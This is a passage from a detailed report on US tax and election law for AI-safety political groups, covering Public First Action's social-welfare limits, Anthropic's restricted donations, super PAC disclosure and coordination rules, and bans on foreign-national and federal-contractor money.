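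As with charities' lobbying, "substantial" has no fixed meaning. Elias Law Group, a firm that advises political clients, cites the same 5 per cent rule of thumb for activities outside a group's exempt purposes. A group that spends $50 million a year could spend almost $25 million of it on election work under the usual reading, but $2.5 million under the 5 per cent rule.

The decision probably does not go this far for election work. The case was about commercial benefits, and Haynes noted in a footnote that either test would have produced the same result, so a later court could treat her choice between them as unnecessary to the outcome. According to Nonprofit Issues' *Tax Court Declines Chance to Define Boundary of 501(c)(4) Exemption*, the Tax Court had avoided the choice by not deciding whether a purpose that was substantial but not primary would have cost the organisation its exemption.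 Even the IRS, in its letter refusing the exemption, had stated that a social welfare group "may engage in substantial non-exempt activities".

There are also good arguments against the court's reading. The Treasury's regulation for charities also uses the word "primarily", but it adds that only an insubstantial part of a charity's activities may fall outside its exempt purposes. The regulation for social welfare groups has no such sentence. Congress also taxes exempt groups on some of their election spending, which would be odd if it thought they could do almost no election work. And the spending-bill clause preserves the standards of 2010, a point the court did not discuss.

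However, Haynes cited decisions from three other appeals courts that used the stricter test for social welfare groups. The government had told her court that the two tests did not differ meaningfully, and the IRS could repeat that argument against a group whose politics it disliked. Covington's *501(c)(4) organizations could face additional scrutiny following court decision* (2024) warned that the ruling could affect lobbying and political work. The ruling binds federal courts only in Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, and Public First Action gives a Washington address. The "more than half" reading will probably survive elsewhere, but a group that spends 45 per cent of its money on elections has a weaker defence than it had before October 2024.

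### Which adverts count?

Whatever the limit is, a group has to know which of its spending counts towards it. A payment to a super PAC plainly does. An advert that praises a senator's position on AI is harder to classify. The main guidance is Revenue Ruling 2004-6, in which the IRS (2004) considered adverts by social welfare groups, unions and trade associations and asked whether each served a political organisation's "exempt function", meaning influencing who is elected or appointed to public office. The IRS cited the same ruling in its 2020 refusal letter when discussing a group's primary activity.

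An advert that expressly urges people to elect or defeat someone counts as election spending. For other adverts, the IRS weighs much the same facts as it later listed for charities, such as whether the advert names a candidate, when it runs, whether the issue divides the candidates and whether the advert is part of an ongoing series. It also considers whether the advert targets voters in a particular election and gives the candidate's position on the issue. An advert is less likely to count as election spending if it names a specific bill, or an event outside the group's control, that the group hopes to influence. The same is true if it mentions the candidate only as an official who can act on the bill or event, or only in a list of the bill's main sponsors.

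All six of the ruling's examples name a candidate and reach that candidate's voters shortly before an election. One is the governor and school-funding advert that the IRS later reused for charities. The other five show what else matters:

| The advert | What decided it | Election spending? |
|---|---|---|
| A police union asks readers to tell both of their senators, one of them up for re-election, to support police funding | It ran regularly all year and did not give either senator's position | No |
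| A trade association says a senator has opposed measures like a pending bill, and asks readers to tell him to vote for it | The Senate was about to vote on the bill | No |
| A health group reports a senator's votes for hospital funding and ends "Let Senator D know you agree" | It named no bill, no vote was due and it was not part of a series | Yes |
| A group that opposes the death penalty asks viewers to tell the governor to stop an execution | The execution was imminent, and the group ran such adverts before every one | No |
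| A similar group asks viewers to demand a moratorium from the governor | No execution was due and the group had run no similar adverts | Yes |

Praise can therefore count as election spending when criticism does not. The ruling on the trade association's advert worried some practitioners. In a letter reproduced in Tax Notes' *Attorneys Raise Concerns About Revenue Ruling on Advocacy Ads*, a law firm told the IRS that it had always treated adverts praising or criticising officials as political if they ran only where those officials faced close elections. The ruling seemed to permit such adverts as long as a legislative vote was coming up, and the firm wrote that it would have to tell its clients this unless the IRS clarified the ruling.

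### Three tests from Public First Action

Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, founded Public First Action. Its super PACs openly support candidates, but the group has also run ads about politicians in its own name.

In the spring of 2026 it ran adverts in New Jersey saying that the state "needs leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer". They asked viewers to call him and urge him to "stand strong for AI safeguards". Transformer suggests that such an advert need not count as political activity, because it does not directly tell viewers how to vote. That is roughly the FEC's test for independent expenditures. The IRS uses a different test, and it counted the hospital advert as political activity even though that advert did not mention voting either.

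Both adverts approve of an incumbent's position, ask people to tell him so and name no bill. The phrase "needs leaders like" goes further than anything in the hospital advert, because it is about who should hold office. The timing helps Public First Action, because its adverts were running by mid-April and New Jersey's primary was on 2 June. Their first weeks would therefore have fallen outside even the 30-day period in the IRS's 2013 offer. Similar adverts about other legislators would also help if they formed a series with its own timetable. Still, the wording is close enough to campaigning that a careful accountant would record the cost as election spending.

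Marsha Blackburn is a senator from Tennessee who ran for governor in 2026. Axios' *Super PACs hunt for the ideal AI candidate* (2026) connects the February advertising about her with two bills, the Kids Online Safety Act and the TRUMP America AI Act, which would write the president's plan for a national AI framework into law. The advertising looks like issue advocacy because the primary was almost six months away and she could act on both bills as a senator. The factor about sponsors would not support that reading, though, if the advertising featured Blackburn rather than merely listing her as a sponsor.

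The same advertising would have been much riskier in the summer, because Marsha Blackburn was by then using the issue to win votes. Three days before the primary, her campaign announced an advert in which the narrator credits her with having taken on "Big Tech to protect our kids online" (*Marsha Blackburn Releases Latest TV Ad in Race for Tennessee Governor*, 2026). The network's February adverts supporting Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska senator seeking re-election, were clearly electoral, because one of its super PACs, Defending Our Values, paid for them.

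In July, Public First Action announced a $15 million project on Republicans who favour AI safeguards. It began with more than $7 million of adverts about four members of Congress, and Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) reports that about a dozen more would follow, along with polling of conservatives. The four had quite different elections ahead of them:

- **Josh Hawley**, a senator from Missouri, was not on the ballot in 2026. Adverts praising him are very unlikely to count.
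- **Tom Cotton**, a senator from Arkansas, had already been through his primary and faced a general election in November. Adverts in July lean towards issue advocacy, and the same adverts in October would lean the other way.
- **Ashley Moody**, a senator from Florida, faced a primary on 18 August. Adverts shown to Floridians in the month before it lean towards election spending unless they concerned an imminent vote.
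- **Byron Donalds**, a Florida congressman running for governor, had a primary on the same day. The Arizona Capitol Times (2026) reports that Public First also ran adverts for him in the governor's race, which would count as election spending.

Members in the later group had backed bills to tighten control over computer chips or worked to keep a ban on state AI laws out of the annual defence bill. An advert that named the defence bill and ran just before a vote on it would resemble the trade association's, while one that only thanked a member for past work would resemble the hospital advert. The group's description of the project also matters, because an IRS examiner would find the word "candidates" more useful than "lawmakers" as evidence of election work. Axios, which saw the announcement first, calls it a project to support Republican candidates in the midterms, while the Washington Examiner's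 *AI safety group launches $15 million campaign for Republicans* refers to support for lawmakers.

### Anthropic's restricted gifts

How Public First Action classifies an advert also affects which donors' money it may spend on it. In February 2026 Anthropic gave the group $20 million. News organisations, including Transformer, assumed the money would reach the group's super PACs, and Anthropic's announcement did not make clear that it could not. In April, Transformer asked Anthropic whether the gift complied with the law barring federal contractors from making political contributions. Anthropic replied that it had "restricted its donation from being used to influence federal elections". Neither Anthropic nor Public First Action had previously disclosed the restriction.

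Transformer argued that the misunderstanding had probably helped the group by making it look like a match for the industry's Leading the Future. That might have attracted other donors and reassured politicians without the group having to spend the money on elections. This is plausible, but the group later raised a good deal elsewhere. By 30 June it had raised more than $80 million, and Axios had learned that none of the $20 million raised in the last ten days of June was a new gift from Anthropic.

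On 21 July Anthropic (2026) announced another $20 million. This time it published the restriction with the gift, and described it as barring the group from using either donation to influence the election of any candidate for federal, state or local office. The April statement had mentioned only federal elections. The broader wording matters because Blackburn and Donalds were running for state office. If Public First Action used Anthropic's money for an advert that amounted to support for either of them, it would break the terms of the gift.

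### What share of its spending was political?

Public First Action does not have to publish its spending as it goes, but its super PACs report what they receive. First-quarter filings showed that the group had given them at least $5.5 million. It gave nearly $10 million more to one of them, Jobs and Democracy PAC, in the second quarter. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, a Bellingcat investigation, lists the group's contributions up to 30 September as $15.4 million to Jobs and Democracy, which supports Democrats, $7.9 million to Defending Our Values, which supports Republicans, and $1 million to the bipartisan Public First PAC, for a total of about $24.3 million.

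The three super PACs' combined receipts would overstate the group's contribution, because Public First PAC passed more than $4 million on to the other two and got much of its money from individuals. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave it $1 million, and Transformer lists several other AI company employees who gave $250,000 or more.

Later transfers were probably small. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026) shows $18.49 million in independent expenditures by Jobs and Democracy as of 1 December, and Transformer's *Defending Our Values PAC* (2026) gives $7.88 million for its Republican counterpart. Together that is $26.4 million, less than the $29.2 million the two had raised by the end of September.

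The test concerns what a group does, so unspent money does not count. Although $24.3 million is 30 per cent of the $80 million that Public First Action had raised, this does not show that the group was 30 per cent political. In mid-April, Carson put its cash on hand at more than $50 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*. If the group had then stopped all its other work and paid only its super PACs, it could have become mainly political while most of its money was still unspent.

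The right figure to divide by is the group's total spending for the year, which will not be public until it files its 2026 tax return. Until then, the share depends on an assumption about that total. The second column below counts only the transfers to super PACs. The third also counts the whole $15 million Republican project, and assumes that the group spent it in 2026 without passing any of it through the super PACs:

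| Total spending in 2026 | Transfers only ($24.3 million) | Transfers and Republican project ($39.3 million) |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 49% | 79% |
| $80 million | 30% | 49% |
| $100 million | 24% | 39% |

The third column is too high, since the project included polling and adverts about Hawley. The second is probably too low, because it leaves out everything the group paid for directly, including the Gottheimer adverts. Counting only the transfers, the group needs to spend more than $48.7 million in total to keep them under half of its spending, and more than $60.9 million to keep them under the 40 per cent limit in the 2013 offer. It has raised enough to do either. To keep the transfers to 5 per cent, it would have to spend about $487 million.

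Anthropic's restricted gifts raise the amount the group can spend on elections, even though none of the money can go to elections. Counting the second gift, the group had apparently raised at least $100 million by late July, $40 million of it from Anthropic. If it spent only the other $60 million, the transfers would make up 41 per cent of its spending, and it could spend at most just under $30 million on elections. If it also spent Anthropic's $40 million on education and lobbying, the transfers would fall to 24 per cent and the ceiling would rise to almost $50 million, all of which would have to come from other donors. Each restricted dollar the group spends lets it move 50 cents of other donors' money from education to elections.

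The test works this way for any group with a large educational programme, and Anthropic need not have intended the effect. The restriction controls what the company's own money buys, but that money can still allow more election spending funded by others. It does so only if the group really spends it on education or lobbying. If the IRS decided that $10 million of adverts recorded as education were about candidates, total spending would stay at $80 million while the political share rose from 30 to 43 per cent.

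The same calculation applies to the group's opponents. Transformer reports that a social welfare group led by Taylor Budowich, a former deputy chief of staff to President Trump, planned to spend $100 million. On the usual reading, it would have to spend more than half of that on something other than supporting or opposing candidates.

### The tax on election spending

A social welfare group that stays below the limit may still owe the section 527(f) tax on its election spending or its investment income, whichever is smaller. Spending through a super PAC does not avoid the tax, because the law also covers spending "through another organization."

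For a group that soon spends the money it raises, the tax is small. Suppose Public First Action held an average of $40 million during 2026 and earned 4 per cent on it. Its investment income would be $1.6 million, far less than its election spending, so it would owe 21 per cent of that income, or $336,000. That is about 1.4 per cent of what it sent to super PACs. The tax would be much larger if the group had sold donated shares at a large gain that year.

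A group can instead set up a separate fund for its election work, which the tax code treats as a political organisation. The IRS explains in Revenue Ruling 2004-6 that such a fund generally has to notify the agency and report its contributions and spending. A group that pays from its general treasury does not have to make those reports, but it pays the tax. On the assumptions above, Public First Action would owe $336,000, a small amount to pay for keeping its donors' names off a public form.

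### The FEC's "major purpose" test

A group that satisfies the IRS can still be a political committee under election law, which would require it to register with the FEC and name its donors. Any organisation that raises or spends more than $1,000 in a year to influence federal elections meets the statutory definition. Read literally, that definition would cover many groups that occasionally mention a candidate, so the Supreme Court limited it in *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976) to organisations that a candidate controls or whose "major purpose" is the nomination or election of candidates.

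The FEC decides case by case whether elections are a group's major purpose, and like the IRS, it has never adopted a percentage threshold. CREW's complaint against Americans 4 Security relies on the group having spent about half its money on federal elections in 2024. CREW also argues that the group had already become a political committee in 2020. The choice of period can decide such a case, because a group may do little in most years and then spend heavily before an election.

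The two agencies also count different elections. The IRS would count adverts for Blackburn or Donalds as candidates for governor, but the FEC's test concerns federal elections. "Major" in the FEC's test need not mean "more than half". A group that spends 40 per cent of its money on federal elections, 30 per cent on lobbying and 30 per cent on research is primarily a social welfare group on the usual reading. But elections are its largest activity, so a complainant could argue that they are its major purpose.

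For Public First Action, the main evidence is its transfers to super PACs, which would make a weak case at 24 to 30 per cent of spending and a much stronger one at 49 per cent. Adverts that the group buys itself could add to the figure. The FEC's *PUBLIC FIRST ACTION INC* lists the group as a filer of reports on "electioneering communications", which are broadcast, cable or satellite adverts that name a federal candidate and reach the candidate's voters shortly before an election, whether or not they urge a vote. Anyone who spends more than $10,000 on such adverts in a year must report to the FEC within 24 hours, so the group has presumably bought some.

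In 2016 a federal judge in Washington held that the FEC, when assessing a group's major purpose, could not simply leave out adverts that stop short of urging a vote. An advert telling New Jersey voters that they need leaders like Gottheimer might therefore count against Public First Action with both the IRS and the FEC, even though it would not be an independent expenditure.

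## What can a super PAC do, and who may not fund it?

A super PAC may spend everything it raises on elections, but it must name its donors and stay independent of candidates. It may take money from individuals, companies, unions and social welfare groups, but not from foreign nationals or federal contractors. Nobody may give to it in another person's name.

### Unlimited money, named donors

In the 2025–26 cycle, an individual could give a candidate for Congress up to $3,500 per election. Daniel Ziegler, a machine learning researcher at Anthropic, gave $790,000, more than 200 times that amount, to Dream NYC, a super PAC supporting Alex Bores, according to Mission Local.

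Money in a super PAC buys less advertising than the same amount in a campaign's account. Shortly before an election, broadcasters must sell candidates airtime at their lowest rate, but they can charge super PACs more.

In an election year, a super PAC reports to the FEC monthly or quarterly. Quarterly filers also report shortly before any election they are spending on, and all super PACs report 30 days after the general election. These reports list each person who has given more than $200 that year, with their occupation and employer. Super PACs must report independent expenditures much sooner, within 48 hours once they have spent $10,000 on a race, and within 24 hours for every $1,000 in the last 20 days before the election. The 48-hour and 24-hour reports list the candidate and the amount, but not the donors.

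Voters can therefore see the adverts before they learn who funded them. Dario Amodei gave $1 million to Public First in May 2026. On 12 June, Public First sent $2 million to Jobs and Democracy PAC, which was spending heavily on Bores. But Public First's *FEC Form 3X* (2026), which covers April to June, was not due until 15 July, three weeks after New Yorkers voted.

Disclosure can also expose a donor to pressure. Curi (2026) reports in *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates* that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, withdrew a $25 million donation from Leading the Future after tech workers objected.

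### When is an advert coordinated with a candidate?

If a group spends money "in cooperation, consultation, or concert" with a candidate, or at the candidate's request or suggestion, the law treats the spending as a contribution to that candidate. Without this rule, donors could avoid the $3,500 limit by paying a campaign's bills. Super PACs may not contribute to candidates, so a super PAC that coordinates an advert with a candidate breaks the law, whatever the advert costs.

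Campaign Legal Center's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) sets out the FEC's three-part test for adverts. An advert must meet all three parts. Suppose an AI policy expert works part-time for both a House candidate and a super PAC, and the super PAC spends $400,000 on television adverts urging people to vote for the candidate.

- Who paid? Someone other than the candidate did, so the advert meets the payment part.
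- What did the advert say, and where? It must be a "public communication", which includes broadcasts, newspapers, billboards, mass mailings, phone banks and paid online adverts, but not unpaid posts. It must also have electoral content. A call to vote for someone is enough, and so is naming a House or Senate candidate to the candidate's voters in the 90 days before an election. This advert meets the content part too.
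- What contact took place? The conduct part covers an advert that the campaign requested, helped to shape or discussed in substance with the super PAC. It also covers some uses of private campaign information by a shared vendor, or by someone who worked for the campaign in the previous 120 days.

The result therefore depends on what the expert does:

| The expert's conduct | Coordinated? |
|---|---|
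| Explains AI bills to the candidate and has nothing to do with the adverts | No |
| Tells the super PAC which voters the campaign's private polling shows it is losing, and helps aim the adverts at them | Yes |
| Passes on the candidate's remark that some television in the last week would help | Yes, if the super PAC then buys it |
| Leaves the campaign, joins the super PAC full-time a month later and plans the adverts around the campaign's private strategy | Yes |
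| Uses only the policy positions on the candidate's public website | Generally no, unless the advert reproduces the campaign's own material |

A super PAC can protect itself with a written firewall that separates staff who work for a candidate from staff who work on adverts about that candidate. One person can't do both jobs under a firewall, so the expert in the example should give up one of the roles or stay out of that race entirely at the super PAC. Working for the campaign unpaid would not solve the problem, because although the 120-day rule covers only employees and contractors, a volunteer can still pass on a request or take part in a substantial discussion.

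The FEC lets groups ask candidates about their positions. An AI safety super PAC may ask every candidate about liability for AI developers and use the answers to decide whom to support, as long as nobody discusses the campaign's plans or needs. Campaigns can also post suggested messages on a public web page where friendly super PACs know to look. This practice, called redboxing, makes the limits on coordination easier to get around.

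Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* reports that a government accountability group was concerned about possible illegal coordination because of Dream NYC's close ties to the Bores campaign. The article does not name the group or describe the ties. Shared friends and donors don't meet the conduct part of the test. An investigator would need evidence that someone had passed on a request or private campaign information, or that the campaign had helped with the adverts.

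### Coordinated canvassing

The FEC is much more permissive about canvassing. In 2024 Texas Majority PAC, a state political committee, asked whether it could pay people to knock on doors for federal candidates after consulting the campaigns. Its scripts and leaflets would expressly support or oppose candidates. The commissioners voted 4–2 that this would not be a contribution. They accepted that the costs were "expenditures", but decided that face-to-face conversation is not a public communication, so canvassing does not meet the content part of the test. They also decided that the FEC's general coordination rule, which covers spending on things other than adverts, did not apply because canvassing is a form of communication.

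Anyone whose plans are the same in every material way may rely on this opinion. While it stands, an AI safety super PAC could apparently agree on a script about AI with a candidate and pay for the whole canvass, but it could not agree with the candidate on the wording of a billboard. The tax-law ban on campaign intervention would still prevent a charity from doing this.

Campaign Legal Center, which seeks more disclosure of election spending, sued the FEC in May 2026 to overturn the opinion. It argues that Congress classified all coordinated expenditures as contributions and that the FEC has no power to exempt canvassing. In 2024 a federal appeals court rejected a similar FEC exemption, which covered coordinated spending only remotely connected to unpaid internet posts.

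The challenge looks strong. The general rule excludes only "coordinated communications" as the advert rule defines them, and the FEC had just decided that canvassing did not meet that definition. The commissioners mainly argued that canvassing is traditional grassroots activity, unlike mass advertising. That argument is somewhat persuasive for volunteers, but this opinion concerns paid canvassers with scripts, and the FEC's own rule already covers paid phone banks.

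### Did *NRSC v. FEC* change the rules?

On 30 June 2026, the Supreme Court struck down all limits on what political parties can spend in coordination with their candidates, overruling a 2001 decision that had upheld them. Each national party committee had been limited to $65,300 per nominee in most House races. Hong, Ricciardelli and colleagues (2026) note in *NRSC v. FEC* that the coordination restrictions on super PACs and social welfare groups remain in effect.

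Super PACs might still use the Court's reasoning to attack other limits in later cases. According to the FEC's *Supreme Court finds limits on coordinated party expenditures unconstitutional* (2026), the Court recognised only one legitimate reason to restrict campaign money, preventing the exchange of contributions for official acts or the appearance of it. But the Court also reasoned that the party limits were unnecessary because the limits on gifts to candidates already provided a safeguard. The ruling therefore gives super PACs only modest help, since letting them coordinate freely would leave the limits on gifts to candidates with little effect.

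The practical effect on AI donors is probably small. Covington (2026) expects spending power to shift towards the national parties, which can now plan unlimited advertising with their candidates. However, an individual may give a national party committee's general account only $44,300 a year, and a company may give it nothing. A gift directed to a particular candidate is also subject to the $3,500 limit.

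### The AI safety super PACs

Public First, the bipartisan super PAC in the network of that name, mainly raises money for the other two, and had reported no independent expenditures of its own by early December. Transformer's tracker gives the donors to all three:

| Super PAC | Raised by 30 September 2026 | Individuals who gave $50,000 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Public First | $4.91 million | Dario Amodei ($1 million), Peter Lofgren ($999,900), Shauna Kravec ($500,000), Jan Leike ($400,000) and Nicholas Joseph ($250,000), all of Anthropic; Michael Cohen of the University of California ($500,000); Kate Woolverton of Google DeepMind ($250,000) |
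| Jobs and Democracy PAC (supports Democrats) | $20.74 million | Jan Leike ($100,000); Girish Sastry, self-employed ($75,000); Todor Markov of Meta ($50,000) |
| Defending Our Values PAC (supports Republicans) | $8.41 million | Jan Leike ($100,000); Todor Markov ($50,000) |

Anthropic staff, including Amodei, gave about $3.15 million of the $3.91 million that Public First received from individuals. Only about 1 per cent of Jobs and Democracy's money and 2 per cent of the money for Defending Our Values came directly from named individuals. Most of the rest came from Public First Action.

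Jobs and Democracy put about four-fifths of its independent expenditures into supporting Bores, according to Transformer's figures, while Defending Our Values spread its spending over ten Republicans, two of whom it opposed. Its largest sum was $1.49 million for Carlos De La Cruz in Texas, Transformer reported.

Guardrails Alliance is separate from this network. It launched on 18 June 2026, five days before the New York primary. Its founders are the Democratic operatives Shaunna Thomas and Leah Hunt-Hendrix, and it had about $5 million available and hoped to raise $15 million, according to Constantin (2026) in *Guardrails Alliance*. Twelve days after the launch, the super PAC had less than $400,000 in cash, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*. It had spent almost $300,000 on Bores, which explains only a little of the difference from $5 million. The rest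 may have been pledges, or money in its social welfare arm.

The super PAC's supporters include tech workers and two education unions, the American Federation of Teachers and the American Association of University Professors. Fearn (2026), in *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President*, reports that seven OpenAI employees had given it more than $215,000 by July. Mission Local counted a combined $205,000 from two OpenAI workers. In October, the super PAC announced $1.2 million of adverts against two Republicans and a Democrat whom Leading the Future had backed.

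In November Public First's Democrats won, most of its Republicans lost, and so did all five of Guardrails Alliance's targets, according to Gage.

### Foreign nationals

Foreign nationals may not give or spend money to influence any federal, state or local election, and nobody may knowingly accept such money from them. Foreign nationals include foreign companies and anyone who is not a US citizen, US national or permanent resident. An AI researcher with a green card may therefore give to a super PAC, but one on a work or student visa may not, however long they have lived in the United States.

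Benjamin Bluman, a Canadian lawyer working in New York on a visa, challenged the ban because he wanted to give money to candidates and to print leaflets supporting President Obama and hand them out in Central Park. In *Bluman v. FEC* (2011), a federal court upheld the ban, reasoning that a country may let only members of its own political community choose its government. The Supreme Court affirmed without an opinion. The lower court noted that the ban does not stop foreign nationals from speaking about issues. A donor in Estonia or Britain may therefore pay for a charity's AI research or a social welfare group's lobbying.

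The ban also covers indirect gifts, so a foreign donor may not fund a super PAC through a nonprofit. Suppose a social welfare group receives $2 million from a British donor and $3 million from Americans, then gives $1 million to a super PAC. The group should be able to show that the $1 million came from the Americans, most simply by keeping the British money in a separate account. The British money can still pay for the group's other work, which frees American money for elections, as with Anthropic's restricted gifts.

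FEC rules bar foreign nationals from taking part in anyone's decisions about election spending, even if the money is kept separate. The director of a sister group in London may share research on American AI bills, but may not help choose which Senate candidates the American group supports. An employee on a visa may write policy papers and volunteer for a campaign without pay, but should not be in the meeting that approves the adverts. A small group with an international staff needs to settle in advance who will make these decisions, and to keep a record.

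The federal ban on foreign money concerns elections to public office, not ballot measures. In 2021 the FEC dismissed a complaint about foreign money in a campaign over a Montana mining measure. Some states have passed their own bans on foreign money in ballot measure campaigns. Ohio's 2024 law also covers green-card holders, and an appeals court let the state enforce that part while a lawsuit continued. Kansas's 2025 law, as the legislature passed it, covers campaigns about constitutional amendments. It also bars donors that have accepted more than $100,000 from foreign nationals in the previous four years. An AI safety charity with one large overseas grant could therefore be barred even if it spent only American money on the campaign. State laws also differ on whether they cover local votes, such as those on data centres.

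### Federal contractors

A business that sells to the federal government may not contribute, "either directly or indirectly", to a candidate, party or political committee (statute quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Millions in possibly illegal contributions have flooded politics this year*, 2025). The ban lasts from the start of contract negotiations until the business finishes the work or the negotiations end.

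This ban applies to AI companies that hold federal contracts but not to their staff. When Brad Carson was planning the Public First network in late 2025, Anthropic had a Defense Department contract worth up to $200 million, according to the Washington Examiner's *New dark money network could exploit campaign finance loophole*. Anthropic could not give to a super PAC while it was a contractor, but Amodei and his employees could give their own money. OpenAI has said that it has given nothing to super PACs and that its employees are free to give personally.

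A contractor may give to a social welfare group for work unrelated to elections. But Craig Holman of Public Citizen told the newspaper that a contractor would break the law if it gave to such a group and earmarked the money for a super PAC.

Federal contractors include people who hold contracts in their own names. An AI safety researcher who signs a personal consulting contract with a federal agency may not give to a super PAC until the contract ends, although an employee of a large contractor may. In *Wagner v. FEC* (2015), a federal appeals court upheld the ban on individual contractors' gifts to candidates and parties. One plaintiff was a law professor whom an agency had hired to write a report.

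In the AI industry, the question has come up over Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine. The government's purchasing agency announced in November 2025 that Perplexity had agreed to supply its product to federal agencies for 25 cents per agency (GSA, 2025). Transformer's tracker lists a $100,000 corporate donation from Perplexity to Leading the Future. Transformer's article describes Perplexity as a government contractor barred from spending on elections, and reports that the money came through "a technically separate entity", Perplex AI.

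The low price would not be a defence, because the ban has no minimum contract value. The separate entity might be a defence, because the FEC has allowed companies to contribute despite a subsidiary's federal contracts if the donor was a genuinely distinct business with enough money from other sources. The gift may have been lawful, depending on when the company made it, which entity was negotiating or held the contract, and where Perplex AI got the $100,000.

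A super PAC must itself check its donations for legal problems and return any that turn out to come from a contractor, according to ProPublica's report on a defence contractor's half-million-dollar gift to a pro-Trump group.

### Giving in another person's name

Nobody may make a contribution in someone else's name, knowingly let their own name be used for one, or knowingly accept one. The person whose name is used is called a straw donor. The ban matters most for gifts to candidates, where a rich donor might give through friends to get around the $3,500 limit, but it applies equally to super PACs, where a donor might use someone else's name to hide the source of the money.

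In AI safety, the most likely breach is an informal one. If a researcher on a visa gives an American housemate $2,000 to donate to a candidate, both break the straw-donor ban, and the researcher also breaks the foreign-national ban. An employer that pays staff a bonus to cover their political donations also breaks the law, even if the staff wanted to give. Urging colleagues to donate their own money is legal as long as nobody pays them back.

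Deliberately breaking these rules can be a crime. Two executives of FTX, the failed cryptocurrency exchange, pleaded guilty to taking part in a straw-donor scheme, in which they made political donations in their own names with money from the trading firm of FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried. Bankman-Fried had been a leading funder of effective altruism.

A social welfare group that gives to a super PAC in its own name is not a straw donor if it decides for itself how to spend its money. If a donor gives the group $1 million on condition that it pass the money to Jobs and Democracy PAC, the donor is the true source, and the super PAC's report should name the donor.

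## How can a charity, an advocacy arm and a super PAC work together lawfully?

A charity may set up a social welfare group as its advocacy arm, and the arm may set up a super PAC. All three can pursue the same cause and share an office and some staff. But the charity may not pay for any election work, and whatever it spends on the arm's lobbying counts against its own lobbying limit.

Many American campaigning organisations work this way. *Affiliations Among Political, Lobbying and Educational Organizations*, a training text for IRS staff written by Thomas and Kindell in 2000, mentions an exhibit from a congressional ethics investigation that listed 26 such families of organisations, including the Sierra Club's. Each family shared one address. The IRS accepts these families partly because the Supreme Court in *Regan* treated an affiliate as the proper outlet for speech that deductible gifts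 may not fund. The IRS warns that its training texts are not legal authority, though it still lists this one on its website.

### What may pass between them?

| From | To | Allowed | Not allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charity | Advocacy arm | Grants for charitable work; grants for lobbying, within the charity's limit; staff time, office space and mailing lists at a fair price | Money for elections; unrestricted support |
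| Charity | Super PAC | Only what it offers every political group on the same commercial terms | Gifts of money, staff time, property or the charity's name |
| Advocacy arm | Super PAC | Money, staff time and office space, which the super PAC reports as contributions | Money from the charity, or from donors whom election law bars |
| Advocacy arm | Charity | Money for anything the charity may lawfully do | Money for anything else |

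The advocacy arm may give the charity any amount without a written agreement. A super PAC has less reason to give to the charity, because political organisations owe tax on income they spend on non-political work. Anything the advocacy arm gives the super PAC counts towards the arm's own election work, which cannot be its primary activity.

### Who may set up the super PAC?

A charity may appoint the board of its advocacy arm, but it may not set up a super PAC or choose who runs one. Thomas and Kindell accept several structures, provided someone other than the charity creates the political committee. The charity can be the parent of an advocacy arm that has its own political committee. A social welfare group can be the parent of both a charity and a political committee. Or the three organizations can be independent, with some directors in common.

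A charity's staff may also start a super PAC as private citizens. They can't use the charity's money, working hours, letterhead or name for it, and the charity can't have the right to approve the super PAC's board. The charity still risks intervening in a campaign if it raises money jointly with the super PAC or times its publications to help it.

A 2020 private ruling makes it look a little less safe for a charity to be the parent of its advocacy arm. The IRS decided that a charity had broken the campaign ban because its wholly owned for-profit company had set up a political committee. Schadler and Ratliff (2024), in *The Connection*, Alliance for Justice's guide to affiliated organisations, think the ruling conflicts with settled law. The ruling sets no precedent, and it involved a company rather than a social welfare group. Still, a cautious charity would leave its advocacy arm's election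 decisions to people the charity does not appoint.

The FEC has approved one way for an advocacy arm to run a super PAC. It allowed the Club for Growth, a social welfare group, to make its own president the super PAC's treasurer, pay the super PAC's running costs and ask the general public for money. The FEC treated the running costs as contributions, which have no dollar limit but which the super PAC must report. According to Schadler and Ratliff, it is unsettled whether the advocacy arm owes section 527(f) tax on those costs.

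Shared staff can also compromise the super PAC's independence from candidates. If an employee briefs campaigns for the charity and also helps plan the super PAC's adverts, the adverts might count as coordinated, even if the organisations divide her salary carefully.

### What keeps the organisations separate?

Thomas and Kindell give four conditions for treating a charity and its advocacy arm as separate. The arm must be a distinct legal entity, usually a corporation. It must keep its own records and bank accounts. The two organizations must divide the time of shared paid staff according to the work done for each, and reasonably divide the cost of anything else they share.

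These conditions allow a good deal of overlap. In 1973 a federal court considered the case of the Center on Corporate Responsibility, a charity with a taxable sister organisation that did work the IRS thought improper for a charity. The two had similar names and shared an office and some staff, and all four of the sister's directors sat on the charity's board of 16. The court still upheld the charity's exemption, because the organisations had separate accounts and presented themselves as separate, and any support from the charity was insubstantial.

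**Boards.** If the advocacy arm only lobbies, Schadler and Ratliff see little risk in giving it the same directors as the charity. The directors can hold the two board meetings back to back, with separate minutes for each. If the arm supports candidates, they advise keeping at least some of the charity's directors, and ideally most, off the arm's board. Thomas and Kindell think the structure alone will rarely prove that a charity directed its arm's campaigning, but the charity's minutes could prove it if they record a discussion of whom the arm should endorse.

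Organisations that share offices and staff need a written cost-sharing agreement and have to follow it. There is no official deadline for the advocacy arm to reimburse the charity, but Schadler and Ratliff suggest 30 to 60 days. Where the right share is unclear, the arm should overpay, because the law restricts payments from the charity to the arm but not the reverse.

The advocacy arm may rent the charity's mailing list at market price, or swap names for a list of equal value. At the guide's example rate of $75 per thousand names, one use of a 50,000-person AI newsletter list would cost $3,750. Renting to a super PAC is harder, because the charity must offer its list to all other political groups and candidates on equal terms. An AI safety charity that rented its list to Public First would also have to offer it to Leading the Future.

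The organisations may use similar names and logos, but the public should be able to tell them apart. Licensing the name also protects the organisation that owns it if the board of another organisation using it later changes direction.

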